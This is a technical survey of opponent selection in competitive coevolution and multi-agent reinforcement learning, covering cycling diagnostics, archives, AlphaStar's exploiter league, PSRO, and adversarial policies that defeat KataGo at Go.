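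Cartlidge and Bullock then tried the method on 45-step networks for sorting 13 numbers, with 30 runs per setting. Reduced virulence gave better networks when each population had 25 members, but the advantage shrank in populations of 50 and 100. That fits their explanation, since a large population is less likely to lose every match. They call the result suggestive, not conclusive. They also suspect that the fixed 25% target kept hosts from reaching perfect solutions in the number game.

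Xie and colleagues' report-writing agents had a similar problem, but a stored report can't be made to compete less strongly, so the fix had to be a change in the scoring.

### How to tell that a run is cycling

Scores during training don't show whether coevolving populations are improving. If predators and prey improve at the same rate, the predators catch no more prey than before and both sides' scores stay flat. The scores also stay flat if neither side improves. Biologists call the first case the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes constant running to stay in place.

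Measuring progress therefore takes extra matches. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress, following earlier work by Miconi. *Local progress* is improvement against current opponents, *historical progress* is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and *global progress* is improvement against all possible opponents. A cycling population can make local progress forever without any global progress. Nobody can test against all possible opponents, so researchers estimate global progress by testing candidates against opponents from separate runs, which the candidates have never met.

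In 1995 Cliff and Miller introduced the *CIAO plot* ("current individual versus ancestral opponent") to show historical progress. After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the other side's best individual from the same generation and from every earlier one, and each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. Under steady progress, the shading changes smoothly because individuals win by more against older opponents. If the populations cycle regularly, the grid has diagonal bands.

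The bands are easiest to explain with a policy that repeatedly plays rock, then paper, then scissors. The table shows the policy's results against its earlier versions.

| Current version | Against 1 (rock) | Against 2 (paper) | Against 3 (scissors) | Against 4 (rock) | Against 5 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (paper) | win | | | | |
| 3 (scissors) | loss | win | | | |
| 4 (rock) | draw | loss | win | | |
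| 5 (paper) | win | draw | loss | win | |
| 6 (scissors) | loss | win | draw | loss | win |

Every diagonal holds a single result, because in a regular cycle the outcome depends only on how many generations apart the two players are.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, looked at 22 published CIAO plots and found none with regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten looked like tartan, with irregular stripes and rectangles. Some researchers had read tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

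To check that reading, Cartlidge and Bullock coevolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations under three sets of conditions. In the first, a player was just three probabilities, and most mutations changed its behaviour slightly. The populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the plot had bands. In the second, a player was a small machine that chose each move according to the opponent's previous moves. A mutation could change its behaviour completely or not at all, so the time needed to find a counter-strategy varied. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot had a tartan pattern.

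The third set of conditions used the same machines but chose parents at random, regardless of score. Nothing was driving a cycle, yet the plot was again tartan, so a tartan plot isn't enough to tell irregular cycling from random drift.

A record of the strategies themselves could distinguish cycling from random drift. In the second experiment, whenever one side's best player favoured rock, the other side's best player went on to favour paper. Random drift produced no such order. This check depends on knowing which strategies to look for, which is easy in rock, paper, scissors and much harder for robots or written answers. Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be more common than regular ones, since evolution doesn't normally find new strategies at a constant rate.

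### Keeping past champions

*New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) introduced an archive called the *hall of fame* to counter forgetting. The algorithm saves the best individual of each generation and tests later candidates against saved champions as well as current opponents. Fictitious play also takes past opponents into account.

Rosin and Belew combined the hall of fame with two other techniques. *Competitive fitness sharing* makes rare victories more valuable. Each parasite is worth one point, split equally among the hosts that beat it, so a host that is the only one to beat a parasite gets the whole point. This protects a candidate with an unusual ability even if it loses most of its games. *Shared sampling* saves computing time by choosing a small set of test opponents that are strong and different from one another.

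They tested the techniques on 3-D tic-tac-toe and on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. According to Todd Hester's course slides, a run stopped when it reached perfect play, a stricter standard than beating the current opponents.

The blog post *methods for competitive co evolution* (2005) quotes an account of the Nim runs that seems to come from Rosin and Belew's earlier paper on these methods. With well-tuned settings, coevolution found a perfect strategy after about 150 million games. For much of that time, one population was trying strategies with a wrong opening move. Such a strategy can never be perfect, but if most of its other moves are good, opponents take a long time to learn to beat it.

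A hall of fame, which is an archive of past champions, tests a policy only against the opponents it contains. In 1998 Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator and prey robots together, with and without such an archive. Simione and Nolfi (2019) report in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that the robots that faced the whole archive kept improving against the archived robots but were less effective than the robots that evolved without an archive.

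Simione and Nolfi suggest that the growing number of old opponents made evolution settle too early on a mediocre solution. The archive then filled with similar champions, and the robots overfitted to them. The archive produced historical progress but not global progress.

### Discarding improvements that don't generalise

Simione and Nolfi's answer was the *Generalist* algorithm, which has no archive. It borrows the machine learning practice of holding back some data to check for overfitting. The algorithm maintains populations of 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, ten robots from one side evolve for 100 generations against ten varied opponents from the other. The algorithm then tests these ten and the 80 existing robots on their side against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80. It is likely to drop a robot that got better against its ten training opponents but worse against the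 other 70.

Simione and Nolfi ran the algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. They also ran a control version in which every robot evolved against all 80 current opponents, with no filter. The control robots showed no historical or global progress. Even after 150,000 generations, they did no better against ancient opponents than against current ones.

With the Generalist algorithm, robots improved in both senses. A predator scores higher the faster it catches its prey, and scores 0 if time runs out first. Predators from the end of the run scored about 0.25 against prey from the same time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Statistically significant global progress continued until about generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey.

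Nolfi and Pagliuca later compared a version of this algorithm with three methods that do use archives. *Archive* saves the best robot of each generation and draws ten opponents at random from all the robots saved so far. *Maxsolve\** limits the archive to 25,000 robots and makes room by removing those that consistently do no better than another member. *Archive\** evolves ten populations side by side that add champions to one shared archive, which makes the opponents more varied.

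Each method had ten runs and the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps. The table gives the average scores of each method's champions against champions from all four methods. A prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases. All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist method improved in every phase. Robots in the other methods sometimes got worse, though less often than they got better. The final robots from the archive methods did steadily better the older their opponents were, but only across the last three to five phases. The final Generalist robots did so across all ten phases.

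Plain archives succeeded here, which conflicts with the 1998 result. One possible reason is the different evolutionary algorithm, which keeps some momentum from earlier updates. Nolfi and Pagliuca expect this momentum to help robots stay effective against opponents from earlier generations. Every method they compared used an archive, a filter or both, so the comparison doesn't show how much the archives contributed.

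The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter either. The Generalist robots also met more varied opponents, because that method had 80 parents on each side, while Archive\* had ten and Archive and Maxsolve\* had one. The control in the earlier experiment is better evidence of the filter's effect, because it had 80 robots on each side and still made no progress without the filter.

Even the best robots had weaknesses that a particular opponent could exploit. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but against one that moved back and forth, it spun harmlessly on the spot.

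### A language model evolves programs for Core War

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, added a language model to this kind of experiment. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called *warriors* share one block of memory and the machine runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code, and a program crashes if it tries to run a cell that contains data instead of an instruction. The last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter such data through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

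The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and edited existing ones. Its weights stayed fixed while the programs evolved. To keep the search varied, the algorithm sorted warriors by how many threads they started and how much memory they covered, and kept the best one of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search found weaker warriors.

They began with fixed opponents. For each of 294 warriors written by people, they ran 1,000 steps of evolution to find a program that could beat it. The table compares the results with those from just asking the model for a warrior.

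| Warriors tested | Share of the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior straight from the model, on average | beats 1.7% |
| Best of eight warriors from the model | at least one beats 22.1% |
| All the evolved specialists together | at least one beats 89.1%, or beats or ties 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | beats or ties 27.9% |

Given almost any single opponent, evolution could find a strategy that beat it, but most of these strategies failed against every other opponent. This is overfitting to a comparator, and the score against the training opponent does not reveal it.

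Kumar and colleagues then let the opponents change. Starting from each of 96 human warriors, they evolved a series of champions, each against the 1 to 10 most recent champions before it. They measured a champion's *generality* by how many of 317 human warriors it beat or tied one-on-one.

Lengthening the history from 1 champion to 10 cut the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77%. Part of this drop follows from the training goal, because the newest warrior in a three-way cycle has to lose to one of the other two. A warrior that beats every champion in its history therefore can't form a cycle with any two of them. A cycle among three champions also doesn't prove that the run returned to earlier strategies.

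Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even when each warrior trained against only the latest champion. One of the best warriors beat or tied about 85% of the human-written warriors. Separate runs also became more similar in behaviour, though not in code. This convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs.

Warriors improved even with a history of 1, which would be surprising if training against only the latest opponent produced nothing but cycling. One possible explanation is that every round started its search from all the earlier champions, so a run with a history of 1 could reuse the older champions' code even though it never had to beat them again. Core War may also have a strong transitive part, in which case warriors can become better all-round fighters while some of them still beat one another in cycles.

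## How do leagues and exploiter agents work, and how much do they add?

An archive can't reveal a weakness that none of its members ever learned to exploit. A league can address this by training exploiters alongside the policy the developers want to use. An exploiter is rewarded only for beating one particular policy or pool.

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see the whole map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached the top league for human players and outranked 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) says that training against a mixture of all past strategies had not been enough to produce strong agents. It compares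 exploiters to practice partners, who help a player improve by exposing flaws and don't need to beat everyone else.

### The three roles in AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has three playable races with different units and buildings. For each race, the league trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, for 12 agents in all. Each began as a copy of a policy trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. The trainer regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the pool as permanent members, and after 44 days there were almost 900 of them.

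Each agent earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and was penalized for diverging from the human-imitating policy. The roles differed in which opponents the agent played, when a frozen copy of it joined the pool, and how often it was *reset* to the human-imitating policy.

| Role | Opponents | When a copy joins the pool | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% frozen main agents that it can no longer beat and frozen main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
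| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus their frozen copies if it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter | All frozen players | After beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the times a copy joins |

If a main agent defends poorly against air attacks, a main exploiter can learn to attack early from the air. Once the exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against all the main agents, a frozen copy of it joins the pool, and the main agents play that copy until they learn to stop the attack. Meanwhile, the exploiter is reset to a policy trained to imitate humans, then looks for another weakness. Without the reset, it might only refine the attack it already knows.

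A main exploiter that almost never wins has little to learn from, so if its chance of beating the current main agent is below 20%, it plays half its games against frozen copies of the main agents, many of them weaker. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the pool can counter. These strategies can have serious weaknesses, since no exploiter trains specifically against them.

The 15% share protects main agents against forgetting. When a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, it plays those games against itself, and self-play then makes up half of its training.

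### Choosing opponents by how often they win

Vinyals and colleagues point out that the equal weights of fictitious play waste many games on opponents that the agent nearly always beats. Their alternative, *prioritised fictitious self-play*, chooses opponents according to the agent's current win rates. If $w_B$ is its win rate against opponent $B$, then

$$\Pr(\text{play } B) = \frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_C f(w_C)}, \qquad f(w) = (1-w)^k$$

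The sum runs over all candidate opponents. A larger $k$ gives the hardest ones a larger share of the games. The table shows how several weightings divide the games among three opponents.

| Weight $f(w)$ | Win rate 0.9 | Win rate 0.5 | Win rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $(1-w)^{1/2}$ | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| $(1-w)^2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $w(1-w)$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

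With squared loss rates, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. They add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games.

This rule makes a policy train more often against a rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose a policy wins 90% of its games against each of 99 opponents but only 10% against one exploiter. Equal sampling gives the exploiter 1% of the games, so the policy can keep a high average without fixing the weakness. Weighting each opponent by the policy's squared loss rate against it raises the exploiter's share to 45%.

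The last weight in the table, $w(1-w)$, favours evenly matched opponents and excludes any that always win or always lose. If an unbeatable fourth opponent joined the three in the table, weighting by squared loss rate would give it 53% of the games, though the policy would learn almost nothing from them. AlphaStar used $w(1-w)$ for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

Prioritised sampling can also stop a policy from going round in circles, as rock, paper, scissors shows. Suppose the pool contains one player that always chooses rock, one that always chooses paper and one that always chooses scissors. The policy plays them with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, a draw counts as half a loss, and $k = 1$. The policy's loss rate against rock is $s + r/2$, and the other two loss rates follow the same pattern. Dividing by their total of 3/2 gives each opponent's share of the games:

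$$\text{rock: } \frac{2s+r}{3} \qquad \text{paper: } \frac{2r+p}{3} \qquad \text{scissors: } \frac{2p+s}{3}$$

Rock scores the scissors share minus the paper share, which simplifies to $\tfrac13 - r$. Likewise, paper scores $\tfrac13 - p$ and scissors scores $\tfrac13 - s$. Each option therefore scores worse the more the policy uses it. If each probability grows in proportion to how far its option's score exceeds the policy's average, as in the replicator dynamics, then

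$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(rps) = 3(r^2+p^2+s^2) - 1 \ge 0$$

with equality only when all three probabilities are one third. Against the latest copy, the product $rps$ never changes and the policy circles forever. Here the product keeps rising until the policy reaches equilibrium, provided that it starts with some chance of playing each option.

This result depends on updating the win rates as the policy changes. With squared loss rates, if the policy finds a complete best response before each win-rate update, it moves from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock. Vinyals and colleagues re-estimated the win rates continuously. They describe prioritised sampling as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result against the pool, but they don't prove that it converges.

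### What AlphaStar's ablations measured

To measure how much each part of the design contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions without some parts. These *ablations* used only one map and one race, with a limit of 10 billion training steps. The Elo ratings below measure strength against a fixed set of test agents, including weaker exploiters from the full league.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
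|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 Elo points, which corresponds to winning roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of games. *Relative population performance*, which measures how well a whole league does against another when each plays its equilibrium mixture of members, rose even more sharply, but it depends partly on how varied the population is. The Elo column is more relevant to a developer who plans to release a single agent. A league with exploiters also trains more agents, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

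In a second set of ablations, Vinyals and colleagues left out exploiters and varied how the main agent chose its opponents. To measure forgetting, they found the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
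| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest version produced an agent within 21 points of the best rating, a difference that barely changes the odds in a single game, but that agent forgot much more. Training only against the archive prevented most of the forgetting but produced much weaker agents in the same number of steps. The half-and-half mixture kept nearly all the speed of self-play, with as little forgetting as the archive methods. Past opponents mainly helped the agent keep what it had learned and made it only slightly stronger.

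Human data made a larger difference than exploiters. An agent that used no human data reached a rating of only 149, while the policy that imitated humans was rated 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from that starting point raised the rating only to 1,020. Adding the anchor penalty raised it to 1,400, a gain of 380 points, compared with 284 for all the exploiters. Rewarding the agent for following strategies sampled from human games raised it further, to 1,540. Much of the variety in AlphaStar's play may therefore have come from people.

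In the full training run, the main agents seem to have mostly avoided cycling. Vinyals and colleagues looked for three-way cycles in which each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. Among the players of one race, they found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains part of the gap. At each stage of training, the equilibrium mixture of the whole pool consisted mostly of recent players, as expected if newer agents are better than older ones.

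The main agents also kept improving against 17 strategies held out of training, such as early air attacks. Their matches against people were a weaker test of exploitability because AlphaStar played anonymously against changing opponents. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not directly test whether someone could find a weakness and use it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five relied mostly on self-play

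OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a very strong player of Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, without any exploiters. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the latest policy played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. Each older version had a quality score that determined how often it was chosen, and the score fell when the latest policy beat it. Playing older versions was meant to prevent *strategy collapse*, in which a policy needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its recent self and forgets how to handle others.

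In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, often because it was losing. Twenty-nine teams won the remaining 42 games. The system played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 characters.

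As well as varying the opponents, Berner and colleagues randomised the characters and the items those characters bought, because they considered varied games necessary for coping with human strategies. Their system shows that self-play with a modest archive of older opponents can reach the highest human level in a complex game, given ten months of training and a very large amount of computation. But they set many details of the system without full ablations, so its success doesn't show how much the older opponents contributed.

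### Solving for the opponent mixture

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both chose opponents by rules of thumb. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, a method from 2017, instead calculates which mixture of opponents to train against. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, describe a loop that, with the payoff table written out as a separate step, goes as follows:

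1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table for a mixture of policies, for example its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to this mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

In rock, paper, scissors, the loop needs only three policies.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Its average score |
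|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any | 0 |

The mixture in the third round is the exact equilibrium. The earlier run of fictitious play was still slightly exploitable after adding more than 15,000 strategies to its archive, because it could only change the mixture by adding more copies.

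PSRO is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games if every best response is exact and the mixture is always an equilibrium of the payoff table. If the best response gains nothing against the mixture, no other strategy can either, so the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. If the best response does gain something, it must be new to the population, because no existing member can gain against the population's own equilibrium. Each round therefore either finds an equilibrium of the full game or adds a new strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many strategies to add.

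PSRO can take a very long time to converge. It generalises an older algorithm called double oracle, for which Zhang and Sandholm proved exponential lower bounds in 2024. Each new policy must also play every existing one to complete the payoff table, and a population of 900, about the size of AlphaStar's pool, has more than 400,000 pairings. Finding each best response also takes a lot of computation. As with fictitious play, the convergence guarantee no longer strictly holds when reinforcement learning only approximates the best responses.

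A league trains faster than PSRO but lacks its guarantee. AlphaStar's main agents trained continuously for 44 days, without waiting for a best response to finish training. Each ended as a single policy that was ready to play, whereas PSRO's guarantee applies only to a mixture of stored policies.

When training rounds are limited, other ways of choosing opponents can work better than solving for the table's exact equilibrium. Li and colleagues used a language model to write and improve code for choosing the mixture of opponents, then simplified the result by hand. They compared methods after 100 rounds of PSRO on 18 small games, mostly variants of poker, dice and card games. The baselines included equal weights and, for two-player games, the exact equilibrium. Both the original and simplified versions gave lower exploitability than every baseline in 12 games and ranked in the top three in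 all 18. The games were small enough to calculate best responses exactly, so it is unclear how well the advantage would carry over to neural networks that learn only approximate ones.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, used both PSRO and a league to train teams of 11 simulated football players. They first used PSRO to build a population quickly, then a league without league exploiters to improve general skill. To save time, they started each new PSRO policy from the previous best response rather than from scratch, but this made the policies' playing styles more alike.

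In one run, this shortcut preserved a weak style of play learned against a fixed opponent. Song and colleagues included the game's built-in team in the starting population. The first policy learned to beat it by charging forward, which exploited a flaw in how the built-in team handled the offside rule. Later policies inherited this style and changed just enough to beat their predecessors, for instance by shooting more accurately, but they still had almost no defence. Some could beat a policy that beat the built-in team but lost to the built-in team themselves, which is a three-way cycle. Changing the extra rewards for particular football skills didn't make the policies abandon this style.

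### Leagues on smaller budgets

Most research groups have far less computing power than AlphaStar used. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. The agents got stronger, but in several repetitions the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the league used only a narrow range of units. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents didn't explore enough.

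They solved this by starting exploiters from different points. They divided human games by unit type or strategy and tuned a copy of the human-imitating policy on each part, so that each exploiter began with a speciality. Other new exploiters continued training from older ones whose strategies still worked against the league, instead of starting again as AlphaStar's main exploiters would have. As a result, the main agent faced many more strategies.

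Han and colleagues also added hand-written rules about the game's basic logic and, for the last 15 days, a penalty that kept each agent close to a recent copy of itself. After 57 days on 144 graphics processors, their agents beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. The agents played only one race on one map and could see more of the map at once than AlphaStar could. Because the final system combined several changes, these matches don't show how much the specialised exploiters contributed. But the failed first attempt shows that adding exploiters doesn't guarantee variety, because exploiters that all start from the same place and explore too little may keep finding the same few strategies.

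Huang, Wu and colleagues, also at Tencent, likewise changed how exploiters train. They gave each exploiter a specific goal and report that this made them much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

Another way to save computation is to help exploiters learn faster. An exploiter normally gets its reward only when the game ends, so it takes many games to work out which moves mattered. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, add a signal from the frozen opponent, which already estimates how well it is likely to do from any position. While the game is in progress, the exploiter's reward for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

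$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \alpha\gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{opp}}(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the next state and $Q_{\text{opp}}(s',a')$ is the opponent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action $a'$ there. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added signal. The exploiter therefore earns more for reaching positions that the opponent considers bad for itself.

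Errors in the opponent's estimates matter most when it wrongly rates a position as safe, because the added signal then steers the exploiter away from the weakness it should find. Bairamian and colleagues therefore kept the signal weak, with $\alpha = 0.01$ in their largest experiment. In Connect Four, an agent that relied entirely on its opponent's imperfect estimates failed to learn, while one that combined them with the real result learned faster than an ordinary agent.

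The largest experiment used For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, with one main agent and one exploiter training at a time. Bairamian and colleagues counted an exploiter as successful once it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 for the standard reward. In the Atari game Boxing, the method beat a reward given only at the end but did worse than a reward for every punch landed.

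Among the main agents from the best run with each kind of exploiter, the one trained with minimax exploiters beat the one trained with standard exploiters in 80% of duels. It beat those trained with exploiters using two hand-designed rewards in 66% and 70%. But a higher exploiter success rate did not always produce a better main agent. In 24-hour runs, exploiters that lost reward for being hit succeeded more often than standard ones, yet the resulting main agent won only 33% of its duels against the one trained with standard exploiters. An exploiter's value depends on which weaknesses it finds, and a count of successful exploiters doesn't measure that. The comparison used only the best run of each kind, so it is unclear how reliable the differences are.

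### Simpler pools in recent tests

Several recent systems borrow parts of AlphaStar's league but train without exploiters. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) tested prioritised sampling on a simple fighting game built around attacks and movements that counter one another. The baseline was self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The prioritised version played against its current copy in 80% of games and against one of up to 16 stored copies in the rest. It weighted the stored copies by the square root of its loss rate against each, which favours difficult opponents only mildly.

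The prioritised policies outperformed those from every other method in direct matches. McDonald and colleagues then trained new opponents to beat each finished policy, with 15 such runs per method, and found no significant difference in exploitability between prioritised sampling and either of two versions of plain self-play. One of those versions used the same learning rate and schedule for encouraging random exploration as the prioritised version, so the two differed mainly in their choice of opponents.

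A third approach, EMAgnet, penalised the policy for moving away from a running average of its own past weights. It beat both versions of plain self-play in direct matches, but the new opponents exploited it most consistently. McDonald and colleagues tuned all the methods only lightly and draw no firm conclusions about which is best. Their result is also weak evidence about full leagues, since their league had no exploiters and played only a fifth of its games against past opponents.

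In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a racing drone against its own past copies 75% of the time, with newer copies more likely, and against a fixed pool of 20 other policies 25% of the time. Four of the 20 had learned to fly as fast as possible without regard to other drones. The other 16 came from groups of four drones that had trained together.

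Geles and colleagues compared this mixture with training on past copies alone. When each policy raced copies of itself, both methods completed about 90% of the course on average with four drones, the number used in training. With more drones, the mixture did better than past copies alone, and it still completed 56% of the course with eight. It also did better in 64,000 simulated races against varied opponents, but these included the same types of policy as its fixed training pool, which gave it an advantage. Racing isn't zero-sum, because a collision can eliminate both drones. Reckless opponents may therefore be useful here in a way they wouldn't be in a two-player contest.

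The drones that had trained together show why outsiders can help. They almost never collided with one another, because they had settled on compatible racing lines. But they had overfitted to their training partners, so average completion fell to about 60% when each policy raced copies of itself instead.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker policy against three kinds of opponents: a small league of its highest-rated past copies, a buffer of other past copies, and hand-made players with obvious flaws, such as betting almost every time. To win more from weak opponents, it also gave the policy a record of previous hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, the policy won about 1.1 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard forced bet) from the flawed players in its training pool, and slightly more from flawed players outside it. A similar policy, trained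 only against a league and without the record of previous hands, won about 0.5 from the players in that pool.

Most of that gain depended on the policy's memory. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of previous hands, the same policy's winnings fell to about 0.5 per hand against both groups. A policy that can't tell which opponent it is facing has to play the same way against all of them, so a varied pool can't help it exploit their different weaknesses.

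Murgoci and colleagues also played the policy against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc poker to check that it had not become reckless, and the policy came close to breaking even. This is a weak test of exploitability because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit mistakes. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium mixture.

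## Does beating the whole pool make a policy hard to exploit?

A policy can beat every member of its pool and still lose badly to an opponent outside the pool, so exploitability has to be measured separately from the win rate against the pool. To measure it, a tester freezes the policy, trains a new opponent only to beat it, and records how often that opponent wins.

Even the second measurement gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If $B$ is the set of opponents that the tester has tried against policy $\pi$, then

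$$\max_{\pi' \in B} \mathcal{P}(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The right side is the policy's exploitability. If an exploiter wins 70% of its games, exploitability is at least 0.2. If it wins only 40%, that is little evidence that the policy is hard to exploit, because longer training or a different starting point might have produced a better exploiter.

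### A novice that beats KataGo

The best-known example comes from Go. KataGo learned the game by self-play, and in 2022 it was the strongest Go program open to the public. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained exploiters against frozen copies of it. Each exploiter, or *adversary*, started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player loses almost every game against a strong one, so the adversary first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search. (Search is counted in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.)

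The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It trained with 0.13% of the computation that KataGo had used, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After KataGo got a hand-written rule about when to pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program, and it produced a very different adversary. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

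This *cyclic* adversary leads KataGo into building a circular chain of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to the team's Go expert, someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves to save the chain.

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the spinning top hypothesis, which holds that play should become more transitive as skill rises. The small-board Go agents used as evidence for that hypothesis were search programs of varying strength. None had trained to beat one particular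 opponent, and a population without such exploiters can make a game look more transitive than it is.

The team's expert learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

### Training on the attack

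In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its self-play training so that about 0.08% of games started from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched with 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the updated networks. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a looped group. But its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so exploiters evidently overfit to their targets too. The new attack was also harder to train, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit.

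Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that hope with three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-picked positions, which by then had gone on for much longer. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which the defender trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*. The table gives the results of new adversaries against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

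| Defence | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
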